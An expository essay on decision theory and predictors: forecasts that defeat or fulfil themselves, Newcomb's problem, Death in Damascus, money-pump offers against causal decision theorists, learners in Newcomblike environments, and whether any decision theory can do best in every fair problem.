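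Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. They also point out that a version of the paradox arises without determinism. A being that received information directly from the future, without using laws or calculations, would have the same trouble with the device. They compare the paradox to the claim that somebody correctly predicts you will eat eggs tomorrow, and that hearing this will make you eat something else. This claim contradicts itself whatever the laws of nature are.

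Takács draws the opposite conclusion, that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism". As Takács defines it, that doctrine includes the claim that a predictor within the physical world could, in principle, calculate every event in advance. The paradox does count against this claim, but not against the ordinary claim that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, because the box and the predictor can both be deterministic. Determinism doesn't guarantee that some machine could correctly announce every future event.

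### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster can give a probability instead of naming a single outcome. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability q that the device will output 1, and the device responds to the announcement. Let f(q) be the actual probability of a 1 after the forecast q. The forecast is right if f(q) = q, which makes q a fixed point of f.

One device outputs 1 if q, the forecast probability that it will output 1, is below one half, and outputs 0 otherwise. Every forecast then misses the actual probability by at least one half, so the device has no fixed point.

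Another device outputs 1 with probability 1 − q, where q is the forecast probability of a 1. The forecast is right if q = 1 − q, so the forecaster can announce one half. Scriven seems to have overlooked this possibility when he argued that an avoider can falsify statistical predictions just as easily as definite ones. He suggested that if the predictor expects a certain kind of choice r% of the time, the avoider can make it (100 − r)% of the time, but this rule makes a forecast of 50% correct.

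The important difference between the two devices is that the first one's response jumps. If f is continuous, it always has a fixed point. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line, where the actual probability equals the forecast, at q = 0 and ends on or below it at q = 1. A graph without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal at some q from 0 to 1.

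In 1954, two papers used fixed points to answer the worry that published forecasts about society must defeat themselves. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt mainly with economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with polls. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% drives away half a point of support. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 55%. The correct forecast solves

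q = 60 − (q − 50)/2,

which gives about 56.7%. The pollster can publish that figure, and the voters' reaction will make it true.

Scriven replied that voters' reactions may change abruptly at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote, but would lose six points if a forecast showed the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a vote of 48%, and any other forecast leads to 54%, so no forecast is right. If the candidate would lose only three points, a forecast of 51% would be right.

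In practice, the jump might be a steep slope. If the six-point drop happened steadily as the forecast rose from 49.9% to 50.1%, a forecast of about 50.03% would be right. But the pollster would have to know the voters' reactions very precisely, since changing the forecast by a tenth of a point could change the vote by three points. Scriven also notes that Simon's pollster knows two things the voters don't: how they would have voted without a forecast, and how they respond to one. He thinks one rich person could deliberately falsify the forecast. So even if a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not be able to find it, and it may change once other people know how the forecaster found it.

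### Reflective oracles

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) used fixed points to model agents that reason about each other. Like Kusum's predictor in the previous section, these agents consult a reflective oracle. They can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer randomly.

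Suppose two agents play matching pennies, and each can ask an oracle whether the other plays heads with probability above one half. The first agent is trying to match the second, so it plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The second does the reverse. No pair of definite answers is consistent. If the oracle says that the first agent probably plays heads, the second plays tails, so the oracle must tell the first that the second probably plays tails. The first then plays tails, which makes the oracle's original answer wrong. The opposite answer fails in the same way. The only consistent solution is for each agent to play heads with probability exactly one half, with the oracle answering both questions by the toss of a fair coin.

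This is also the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues show more generally that agents that use a reflective oracle to maximize their expected payoffs play Nash equilibria. The oracle is an idealization, because no ordinary program can answer every such question.

The random answers remove the jump that left the first device without a fixed point. That device's graph drops from 1 to 0 at one half, skipping over the diagonal. If the device can also behave randomly at exactly one half, a vertical line fills the gap and crosses the diagonal. This works only because the oracle gives the device just a yes or a no, with no indication of whether the answer came from a coin toss. If the device received the exact forecast "one half", it could respond by always outputting 1.

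## What happens when the environment predicts the agent's choice?

The box with two lights falsifies predictions about itself. Decision theorists also study the reverse case, in which the environment predicts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs before the agent acts. When the agent chooses, it can no longer affect the prediction. But since the prediction is usually right, the agent's choice is evidence about which payoffs the environment has set. Philosophers disagree about how the agent should use this evidence, and an adversary can make money from agents that follow some of their answers.

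### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who first formulated it. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

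Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential decision theorist weights each outcome by its probability given the agent's choice. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box.

A causal decision theorist considers only what the choice can bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one. The choice can't change whether the million is in the opaque box, so the causal theorist uses the same probability p that it is there for both options. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal theorist takes both.

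In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and they cite this as evidence against causal decision theory, which recommends taking both. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu, 2018) sets out the philosopher James Joyce's version of this reply, which is that the two groups had different options. Those who took both boxes probably had a choice between $1,000 and nothing, and they chose the $1,000. *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* (Borchert, 2023) gives another reason to distrust the one-boxers' argument. If both boxes are transparent, evidential and causal theorists will all take both, yet people who would leave the $1,000 behind still end up richer.

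Newcomb's predictor gives a million dollars to anyone it expects to take one box, so it is not an adversary. Other problems combine the same kind of predictor with payoffs that work against the agent.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned an old story into the problem now known as *Death in Damascus*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because the appointment was in Aleppo. In the decision problem, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which Death compiled weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. The man will die only if the book names the city he is in.

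Suppose survival is worth 100 and death 0, and Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. If the man assigns probability q to Death being in Damascus, a causal reasoner values going to Aleppo at 100q and staying in Damascus at 100(1 − q). A man who is sure he will stay has q = 0.99, so he values Aleppo at 99 and Damascus at 1. If he then decides to go to Aleppo, q falls to 0.01 and the values swap. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is evidence that the other was better. An evidential reasoner values each city at 1 and is indifferent.

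Some decision theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it is still the best option, judged by its causal effects, given what the agent would believe if they knew they would make it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable.

A free coin toss would help if Death could foresee that the man would toss the coin but not how it would land. Death could then do no better than pick a city at random. A man who knows he will toss the coin has q = 1/2, so he values each city and the toss itself at 50. Tossing the coin is therefore ratifiable. This is the same solution as in matching pennies, where each player plays heads half the time.

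Without a coin, the man can deliberate gradually. Suppose he starts out 80% sure that he will stay in Damascus. His probability that Death will be there is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, so Aleppo is worth 79.4 to him and Damascus 20.6. He becomes somewhat more inclined towards Aleppo, recalculates, and repeats this until he is equally inclined towards both cities and values each at 50. As Lu reports, theorists disagree about what he should do next. William Harper held that he should act as a chance device that picks each city half the time. Joyce allows him to pick either city by any arbitrary tie-breaker.

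Deliberation of this kind may also narrow the gap between the two theories. An agent that examines its own beliefs and desires might already know everything its choice would reveal about the prediction. The choice would give it no further evidence, so an evidential reasoner would take both of Newcomb's boxes. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that this happens in some models of deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

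### Dicing with Death

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells the result of a fair coin toss. Death can predict whether the man will buy it, but not how the coin will land. The man goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. If the coin costs 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Option | Expected payoff if Death is in Damascus | Expected payoff if Death is in Aleppo | Average payoff of people who choose it |
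|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the toss | 49 | 49 | 49 |

A causal reasoner refuses the coin, which is worth 49, because at least one of the two cities is always worth 50 or more. Their values, 100(1 − q) and 100q, add up to 100. The same reasoning rules out paying any fee above zero. Yet people who buy the toss survive half the time, compared with one time in a hundred for people who choose a city themselves. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

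Lu accepts the arithmetic but denies that buying the toss is rational. If the man can choose at random, or flip his own penny, he has no reason to pay the merchant. The example therefore works only if Death can predict anything the man does without the merchant's coin, and Lu doubts that Death could. Death might look for patterns in the man's past behaviour, but the man has never been in this situation before. Simulating the man's deliberation would show Death only that it ends evenly balanced, not which option the man then picks.

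Lu's argument about simulation doesn't apply to every agent. For example, a program that breaks ties alphabetically would always go to Aleppo, and anyone who ran a copy of the whole program would find this out. Death doesn't have to be nearly infallible either. If he predicts correctly with probability r, people who choose a city get 100(1 − r) on average, which is less than 49 once r exceeds 51%.

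Lu also uses two football examples to explain why so many people would buy the toss. In both, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's movements for clues. The gadget makes those clues useless, so a causal reasoner will use the gadget. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget now does nothing but leave a scar, and that people who would pay the merchant are mistakenly imagining the goalkeeper with his eyes open. But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget will score about fifty times as often as those who don't. The second example seems to restate the disagreement without settling it.

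Wolfgang Schwarz's reply to Ahmed, also titled *Dicing with death*, distinguishes four cases by what Death can predict. He first supposes that a causal reasoner deliberates until evenly balanced between the options, then lets some tie-breaker decide. With the numbers used here, the average payoffs are as follows:

| What Death can predict | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 50 | 49 |
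| Only the coin | 50 | 1 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 1 | 49 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows favour the causal reasoner only because the evidential reasoner cannot choose to be undecided. If he could, he would treat his own tie-breaker as a free coin and also get 50.

Ahmed's case is the third row, and Schwarz argues that causal decision theory doesn't really recommend indecision there. An undecided man who knows that Death has foreseen how he will break the tie expects to die, so any definite choice looks better to him than staying undecided. But he can't settle on a city or on the coin, because if he expects to buy the toss, he would rather save the fee. So no state of mind is stable. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may have no answer here, or may need a further rule for ranking unstable states, and he notes that resolving to toss the coin would rank highest on one natural measure.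 He also tests the intuition behind Ahmed's case by supposing that the man must give up his arms to toss the coin, rather than pay the original fee. If the man is confident that he will toss it, he could go straight to Aleppo instead and have an even chance of surviving with his arms intact.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares accept Ahmed's counterexample and use it to argue for functional decision theory. An agent following this theory chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, assuming that any accurate model of the procedure has the same output. If the procedure outputs "Aleppo", so does Death's model, and the man dies. On this view, the man should buy the toss. But the theory needs an account of what would have happened if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, which Levinstein and Soares leave to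 future work.

### The adversarial offer

Death's victim has no safe option, so a causal theorist can blame the victim's losses on the situation. An agent that paid to enter a losing game would be harder to excuse. LessWrong's page *Death in Damascus* describes such a case. When the man chooses a city, he can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. Whatever q is, a causal reasoner thinks he has at least an even chance of surviving in one of the cities, so he values the ticket at $5.50 or more and buys it. After choosing, he realizes that he will almost certainly die and sells the ticket back for a cent.

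In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), the predictor is a seller rather than Death. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one box or none. The day before, she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to take. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

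A causal reasoner will always want one of the boxes:

- Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller expected him to take box 1, box 2 and neither box. They add up to 1.
- Box 1 contains money unless the seller expected him to take it, so it contains money with probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁.
- These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
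- That box is therefore worth at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 more than nothing.

But a purchased box contains money only 25% of the time, so buyers lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. An evidential reasoner foresees this loss and declines to buy, while a causal reasoner recognizes it only after paying.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think this loss is worse than ending up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Any theory does worse than some rival in an environment that pays people for following the rival, but here the buyer gives away money he could have kept. The seller also profits, so she has a reason to make the offer.

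The seller can still profit if she predicts correctly only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal reasoner still values one of them at least $0.05 above its price, and buyers lose about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who knew the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) lists a similar game among the ways even a superintelligent AI system might predictably lose.

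Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the loss is certain. The seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causal reasoner knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and, judging that purchase as an outsider would, expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays her to cancel, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes. Philosophers call a series of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

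A causal theorist can reply that people often have good reason to see a decision differently at different times. For example, causal reasoners would pay to commit themselves to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor examines them, but afterwards they will take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the examination explains this change, because it ends the agent's influence over the box. Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made her prediction. On Monday, the buyer could instead choose a policy for both days and stick to it. He would then avoid the certain loss, because refusing both offers costs nothing and so he would never pay the $0.20. But he can't affect Sunday's prediction, so a policy of buying one of the boxes looks best to him, and he still loses $0.25 on average.

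### Can the buyer avoid the loss?

The buyer would profit on average from the original offer if he chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. He would find $3 at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average. But causal decision theory never requires him to toss the coin. He never values the toss more than the better of the two boxes, so he tosses only if he values the boxes equally, and even then he may choose in some predictable way instead. Adding one cent to box 1 might be enough to remove the tie.

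The seller can also punish randomizing. Suppose she watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so a causal reasoner won't do it and goes back to buying the box that looks better. Causal theorists might object that no seller could detect every way of randomizing, but Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting randomization is harder than predicting the choice.

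Requiring ratifiability doesn't help a buyer who can't randomize, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he knows he will take box 1, he thinks box 2 probably contains the money. If he knows he will decline, he thinks the seller probably expected this and filled both boxes, so he expects to gain at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 by buying either one.

Another reply is that the buyer shouldn't have precise probabilities for what the seller predicted. Borchert makes this argument about the Frustrater, a similar problem by Spencer and Wells. An agent can take a red box, a blue box or an envelope containing $40. A predictor has already divided $100 between the boxes. It put all the money in the blue box if it predicted the agent would take the red one, all of it in the red box if it predicted the blue one, and $50 in each if it predicted the envelope. A causal reasoner with precise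 probabilities values one of the boxes at $50 or more, so it takes that box and usually finds it empty.

Borchert points out that the agent can infer from the predictor's track record how likely the red box is to be empty if he takes it, but not how likely it is that the predictor expected him to take it. If his evidence supports no precise probability for that prediction, he cannot calculate the causal value of either box, so causal decision theory gives him no advice rather than bad advice. It also gives him no advice in Newcomb's problem, unless causal theorists add a separate principle that agents should take an option that is better in every state, which Borchert thinks they can do.

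Imprecise probabilities alone don't stop the buyer from accepting the adversarial offer. The derivation above works for every precise probability assignment, so under each one he considers, buying some box is better than declining, though which box varies. To decline, he also needs a cautious decision rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest maximin, which here means judging each option by its lowest expected value under any of the assignments. He will then decline as long as, for each box, at least one assignment gives it less than a 1/3 chance of containing money. He will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every assignment. An infra-Bayesian agent also judges options by the worst case over a set of probabilities.

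This reply looks the most promising, since it keeps the main principle of causal decision theory and doesn't depend on a coin. But it gives up the usual rule of maximizing expected utility, so Oesterheld and Conitzer can fairly call it a substantial change to the theory. They consider the adversarial offer a devastating counterexample to the orthodox version.

### Agents that learn

An agent that learns by trial and error might not explicitly follow either theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what such agents learn when the environment responds to their policies, meaning the probabilities with which they pick their actions. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend on the agent's policy.

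Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a type of car never takes risks, they may cut in front of it more often. A trial that switched the car at random between careful and aggressive driving each day would miss this drawback, because the other drivers wouldn't know which style it was using that day.

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy is ratifiable. Otherwise, some action would do better than the ones the policy uses, and the learner would switch to it once its estimates were accurate enough. A learner that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies, because it may never learn how good the other actions are.

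A ratifiable policy can perform poorly. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets an average of 10p when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Its average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one, so a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to taking both, for a reward of 5.

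The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, an agent that plays action A with probability p receives −100(p − 1/2)² + 1 for A and −100(p − 1/2)² for the other action. The best policy plays A 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5 per round. But for any given p, the reward for A is 1 higher, so the only ratifiable policy is to always play A, which earns −24.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time, and this is also the best policy. Whether a learner can reach it depends on how it explores. One common learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward except in a small and shrinking share of rounds, when it explores. It strongly favours one city at any moment, so it can never settle on an even mixture. A softmax learner gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favours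 those with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably reached it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

If the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one ratifiable policy exists. But a learner may never converge to one. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy plays each action a third of the time, and any learner that comes close to it tends to move away again. They prove that, in this problem, softmax learners whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converge.

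Bell and colleagues suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the learner. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper begins to look best. Once the learner switches to paper, scissors begins to look best. In simulations, learners of the first type kept cycling through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues have not proved that this continues forever.

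In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the learner's policy and gives a best response, a learner that converges has found the best guarantee available, because only a maximin policy can be ratifiable. The problems in the other examples arise because the learner values single actions while the environment responds to its whole policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that value whole policies instead. These usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential value among those they consider, so in Newcomb's problem they would take one box.

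## Does every decision theory fail in some environment?

The seller of boxes exploits a particular weakness of causal decision theory, but every decision theory does worse than some rival in some environment. This is trivial if the environment can check which theory an agent follows and fine the followers of one of them. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gets the same result from an environment that doesn't check which theory the agent follows.

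### Skalse's two boxes

For any decision theory XDT, Skalse constructs a problem called DP(XDT), in which the agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. Whoever sets up the problem first works out whether XDT permits taking the opaque box, then leaves that box empty if it does and puts $2,000 inside if it doesn't. The agent knows all this.

If XDT always permits at least one option, there are three possibilities:

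- XDT permits only the transparent box. The opaque box then contains $2,000, so XDT's followers get $1,000 while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- XDT permits only the opaque box. That box is then empty, so XDT's followers get nothing while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- XDT permits both. The opaque box is again empty. A follower who takes it with probability p gets $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, while anyone who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

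So there is always a rival theory, YDT, whose followers do at least as well as XDT's. YDT's followers do better unless XDT permits taking either box and its follower always takes the transparent one. This is the same diagonal construction, applied to a theory's advice instead of a predictor's guess. Randomizing doesn't help XDT's followers, because the opaque box is empty if XDT permits any chance of taking it.

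A follower of a permissive XDT who always takes the transparent box loses nothing, but Skalse replies that following XDT alone doesn't guarantee this. (Skalse describes the lucky follower as taking the opaque box, which seems to be a slip, since that box is empty whenever XDT permits taking it.) We could add a rule to XDT that requires the right choice in DP(XDT), but the resulting theory, XDT+, would have its own problem, DP(XDT+). Similarly, if a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior probabilities, the contents of the box can depend on what the theory advises given those probabilities.

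YDT also has its own problem. Suppose an agent following either theory takes the transparent box in that theory's own problem, but in the other theory's problem works out that the opaque box contains $2,000 and takes that box.

| | DP(XDT) | DP(YDT) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of XDT | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Follower of YDT | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

Simpler theories can also tie in total. If XDT always takes the transparent box and YDT always takes the opaque one, XDT earns $1,000 in each problem, while YDT earns $2,000 in DP(XDT) and nothing in DP(YDT).

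These ties depend on agents facing both problems equally often. If DP(XDT) came up twice as often as DP(YDT), the payoffs in the table would give YDT $5,000 and XDT $4,000. A third theory could earn $2,000 in each problem, but it would do worse than some rival in a problem built from its own advice.

### The nine-dollar rock

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion using a game. Two players each ask for a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the requests total $10 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

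The post is mainly about logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes functional decision theory. Two agents that follow such a theory are alike and share at most $10, so neither can expect more than $5 when they play each other. But a rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9 from a logical decision theorist, who sees that the rock's demand is fixed and asks for only $1.

The post's author extends this to every agent. Call the agent A, and consider what it does when it plays against the $9 rock:

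- If A always asks for $1, consider the problem of playing against A. When A plays against itself, it gets at most $5 on average, but the rock gets $9.
- If A sometimes asks for more than $1, consider the problem of playing against the $9 rock. A gets nothing whenever it asks for more, so it averages less than $1. A rock marked "$1" always gets $1.

Commenters mention agents that give in to unfair demands only some of the time. If A yields to a $9 demand with probability slightly below 5/9, the demander expects slightly less than $5, so there is no incentive to send a rock instead of playing fairly. But if A meets a $9 rock, it earns only about 55 cents on average, less than the $1 rock would earn.

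One commenter objects that rocks have no preferences and so can't be more or less rational than anything. If somebody deliberately put the rock there, the real opponent is that person. An earlier version of the game avoids this objection. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game by Slepnev between a human and an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows the agent is a powerful predictor and asks for $9, so the agent asks for $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less. Another commenter on the rock post thinks such games depend on who can commit first.

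Another objection is that the rock was merely lucky. Buying a lottery ticket doesn't become rational just because the ticket wins. The post's reply is that A knows the rules and its opponent. This is a good reply when A plays against the $9 rock and asks for more than $1, since A knowingly gives up a dollar. It is less convincing when A plays against its own copy, because the copy would do whatever A does, so A could not earn more than $5 on average.

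Some commenters see this as only a "no free lunch" theorem. The author agrees that it is one, but thinks it refutes the common belief that followers of logical decision theory can always imitate whatever agent the environment favours, and so can never regret their theory. In the author's version of the game, the opponent yields only to a natural $9 rock, not to an agent that turns itself into one or builds a robot to ask for $9.

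### Fair decision problems

Defenders of a theory can reply that only fair problems should count. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that no theory can beat all others in every setting, but claim that functional decision theory appears to do better than causal and evidential decision theory across fair problems. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem.

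A decision problem is fair if the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do in that problem, not on why. This definition excludes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people who follow evidential decision theory, and one who pays people for what they would do in some other problem. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor considers only whether the agent will take one box.

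The wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017), also by Yudkowsky, gives a similar definition, in which a fair problem's payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. For example, paying $10 to anyone who picks a certain option is fair, but paying only those who pick it because its name comes first in the alphabet is not.

One commenter argues that playing against a logical decision theorist is unfair by Yudkowsky's definition, because the opponent yields to a natural rock but not to a robot that behaves identically, so the payoff depends on more than behaviour. That is true of this opponent, but the general argument doesn't require an opponent that makes this distinction. Suppose A yields to anything that always asks for $9, whether rock or robot. The payoffs in a game against A then depend only on the players' policies, so the game is fair. A still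 gets at most $5 on average, and the rock still gets $9. The game against the $9 rock is fair too, because the rock's demand doesn't depend on the other player. So the claim that some agent always does best fails even when the comparison is limited to fair problems.

DP(XDT) also seems to satisfy the definition. The payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, and the boxes contain the same amounts whoever is choosing. Skalse points out that the problem can be set up without knowing the agent's theory or predicting its choice. The setup only requires computing what XDT advises, which XDT's followers must be able to do anyway. The problem is also winnable, since one box always contains more money and every agent is free to take it.

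Still, the problem seems designed to hurt XDT. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a very similar case in a footnote. Fiona follows functional decision theory, and someone with a copy of her punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, a causal theorist, might win. The payoffs depend only on what people do, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl". They don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, or whether one always exists.

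Skalse's problem has a counterpart for every decision theory, because the same construction works for each. No theory can guarantee its followers more than $1,000 in its own problem. They get $1,000 if the theory forbids taking the opaque box and nothing if it requires taking it. Comparing how each theory does in its own problem seems more informative than comparing XDT with YDT in DP(XDT) alone, since it doesn't penalize XDT for being the theory named in the problem.

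In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone can define a fair decision problem without favouring one side. The definition requires the outcome to "depend only on" the agent's behaviour, and each theory interprets dependence differently. If it means that the behaviour is evidence of the outcome, evidential decision theory will often do better than functional decision theory. If it means that the behaviour causes the outcome, causal theorists will say Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz can vaguely see an interpretation on which functional decision theorists earn more in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to their theory.

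Yudkowsky and Soares write that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory. Schwarz offers a candidate. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under functional decision theory, he should have children. Someone in his position who followed causal decision theory would have none and be much happier. A defender of functional decision theory could call this problem unfair because it depends on the father's behaviour, but would then have to explain why Newcomb's problem is fair even though it depends on a prediction made before the agent chose.

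### When do two agents face the same problem?

Instead of calling DP(XDT) unfair, a defender of XDT could deny that followers of XDT and YDT face the same problem in it. Skalse distinguishes three senses in which two agents' situations can be the same:

- They are physically equivalent if the environments have the same possible states and actions, and each action has the same consequences and leads to equally valuable outcomes.
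- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

In DP(XDT), followers of XDT and YDT are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theory they follow, their beliefs differ. Taking the opaque box proves to a follower of XDT that XDT permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty, but it proves nothing about XDT to a follower of YDT. So if agents face the same problem only when they have the same beliefs, DP(XDT) doesn't show that YDT outperforms XDT.

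This defence has a drawback, because it also applies to Newcomb's problem. An evidential theorist who knows his own theory can predict that he will take only the opaque box, so he expects it to contain a million dollars. A causal theorist who knows hers can predict that she will take both boxes, so she expects the opaque one to be empty. If two agents face the same problem only when they have the same beliefs, these two face different problems, and the evidential theorist's wealth is not evidence that his theory is better.

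The table compares the two problems when agents know their own theories and can predict their own choices. The physical situation here includes the actual contents of the boxes, as it does in Joyce's reply to the one-boxers.

| What must be the same | Followers of XDT and YDT in DP(XDT) | Evidential and causal theorists in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Physical situation | Same | Usually different |
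| Observations | Same | Same |
| Beliefs | Different | Different |

Functional decision theorists want Newcomb's problem to count against causal decision theory but don't want a problem like DP(XDT) to count against their own theory. They therefore need a standard by which the agents face the same problem in Newcomb's case and different problems in DP(XDT), and none of the rows provides one.

They might find one by considering agents who know which theory they follow but can't predict what it will advise. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential and a causal decision theorist of this kind could have the same beliefs about the box. In DP(XDT), a follower of XDT would still regard taking the opaque box as proof that it is empty, and a follower of YDT would not. But then Newcomb's problem would count against causal decision theory only for agents who can't foresee their own choices, which is a much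 weaker objection.

Another possible defence is that XDT's recommendation is correct even though its followers earn less. As with the winning lottery ticket, the choice that pays most may not be the rational one. Skalse notes that this defence doesn't apply directly, because the agent's information logically implies what the opaque box contains. A better version is that XDT makes the best recommendation it can, since its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one.

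However, it is hard to claim that YDT's followers are wrong to take the opaque box and get $2,000. If both choices are right, the rational choice in a given situation depends on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects it would amount to saying that the agents face different problems after all.

Causal theorists similarly claim that they choose correctly in Newcomb's problem but end up poorer. Anyone who defends XDT in this way can't dismiss that claim just because causal theorists earn less. But this defence of XDT doesn't help causal theorists, because it depends on judging advice by what a theory's followers would get if the theory gave it. By that standard, a theory should advise taking one box, because the predictor would then usually put a million dollars in it.

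### Is there a fact about which theory is best?

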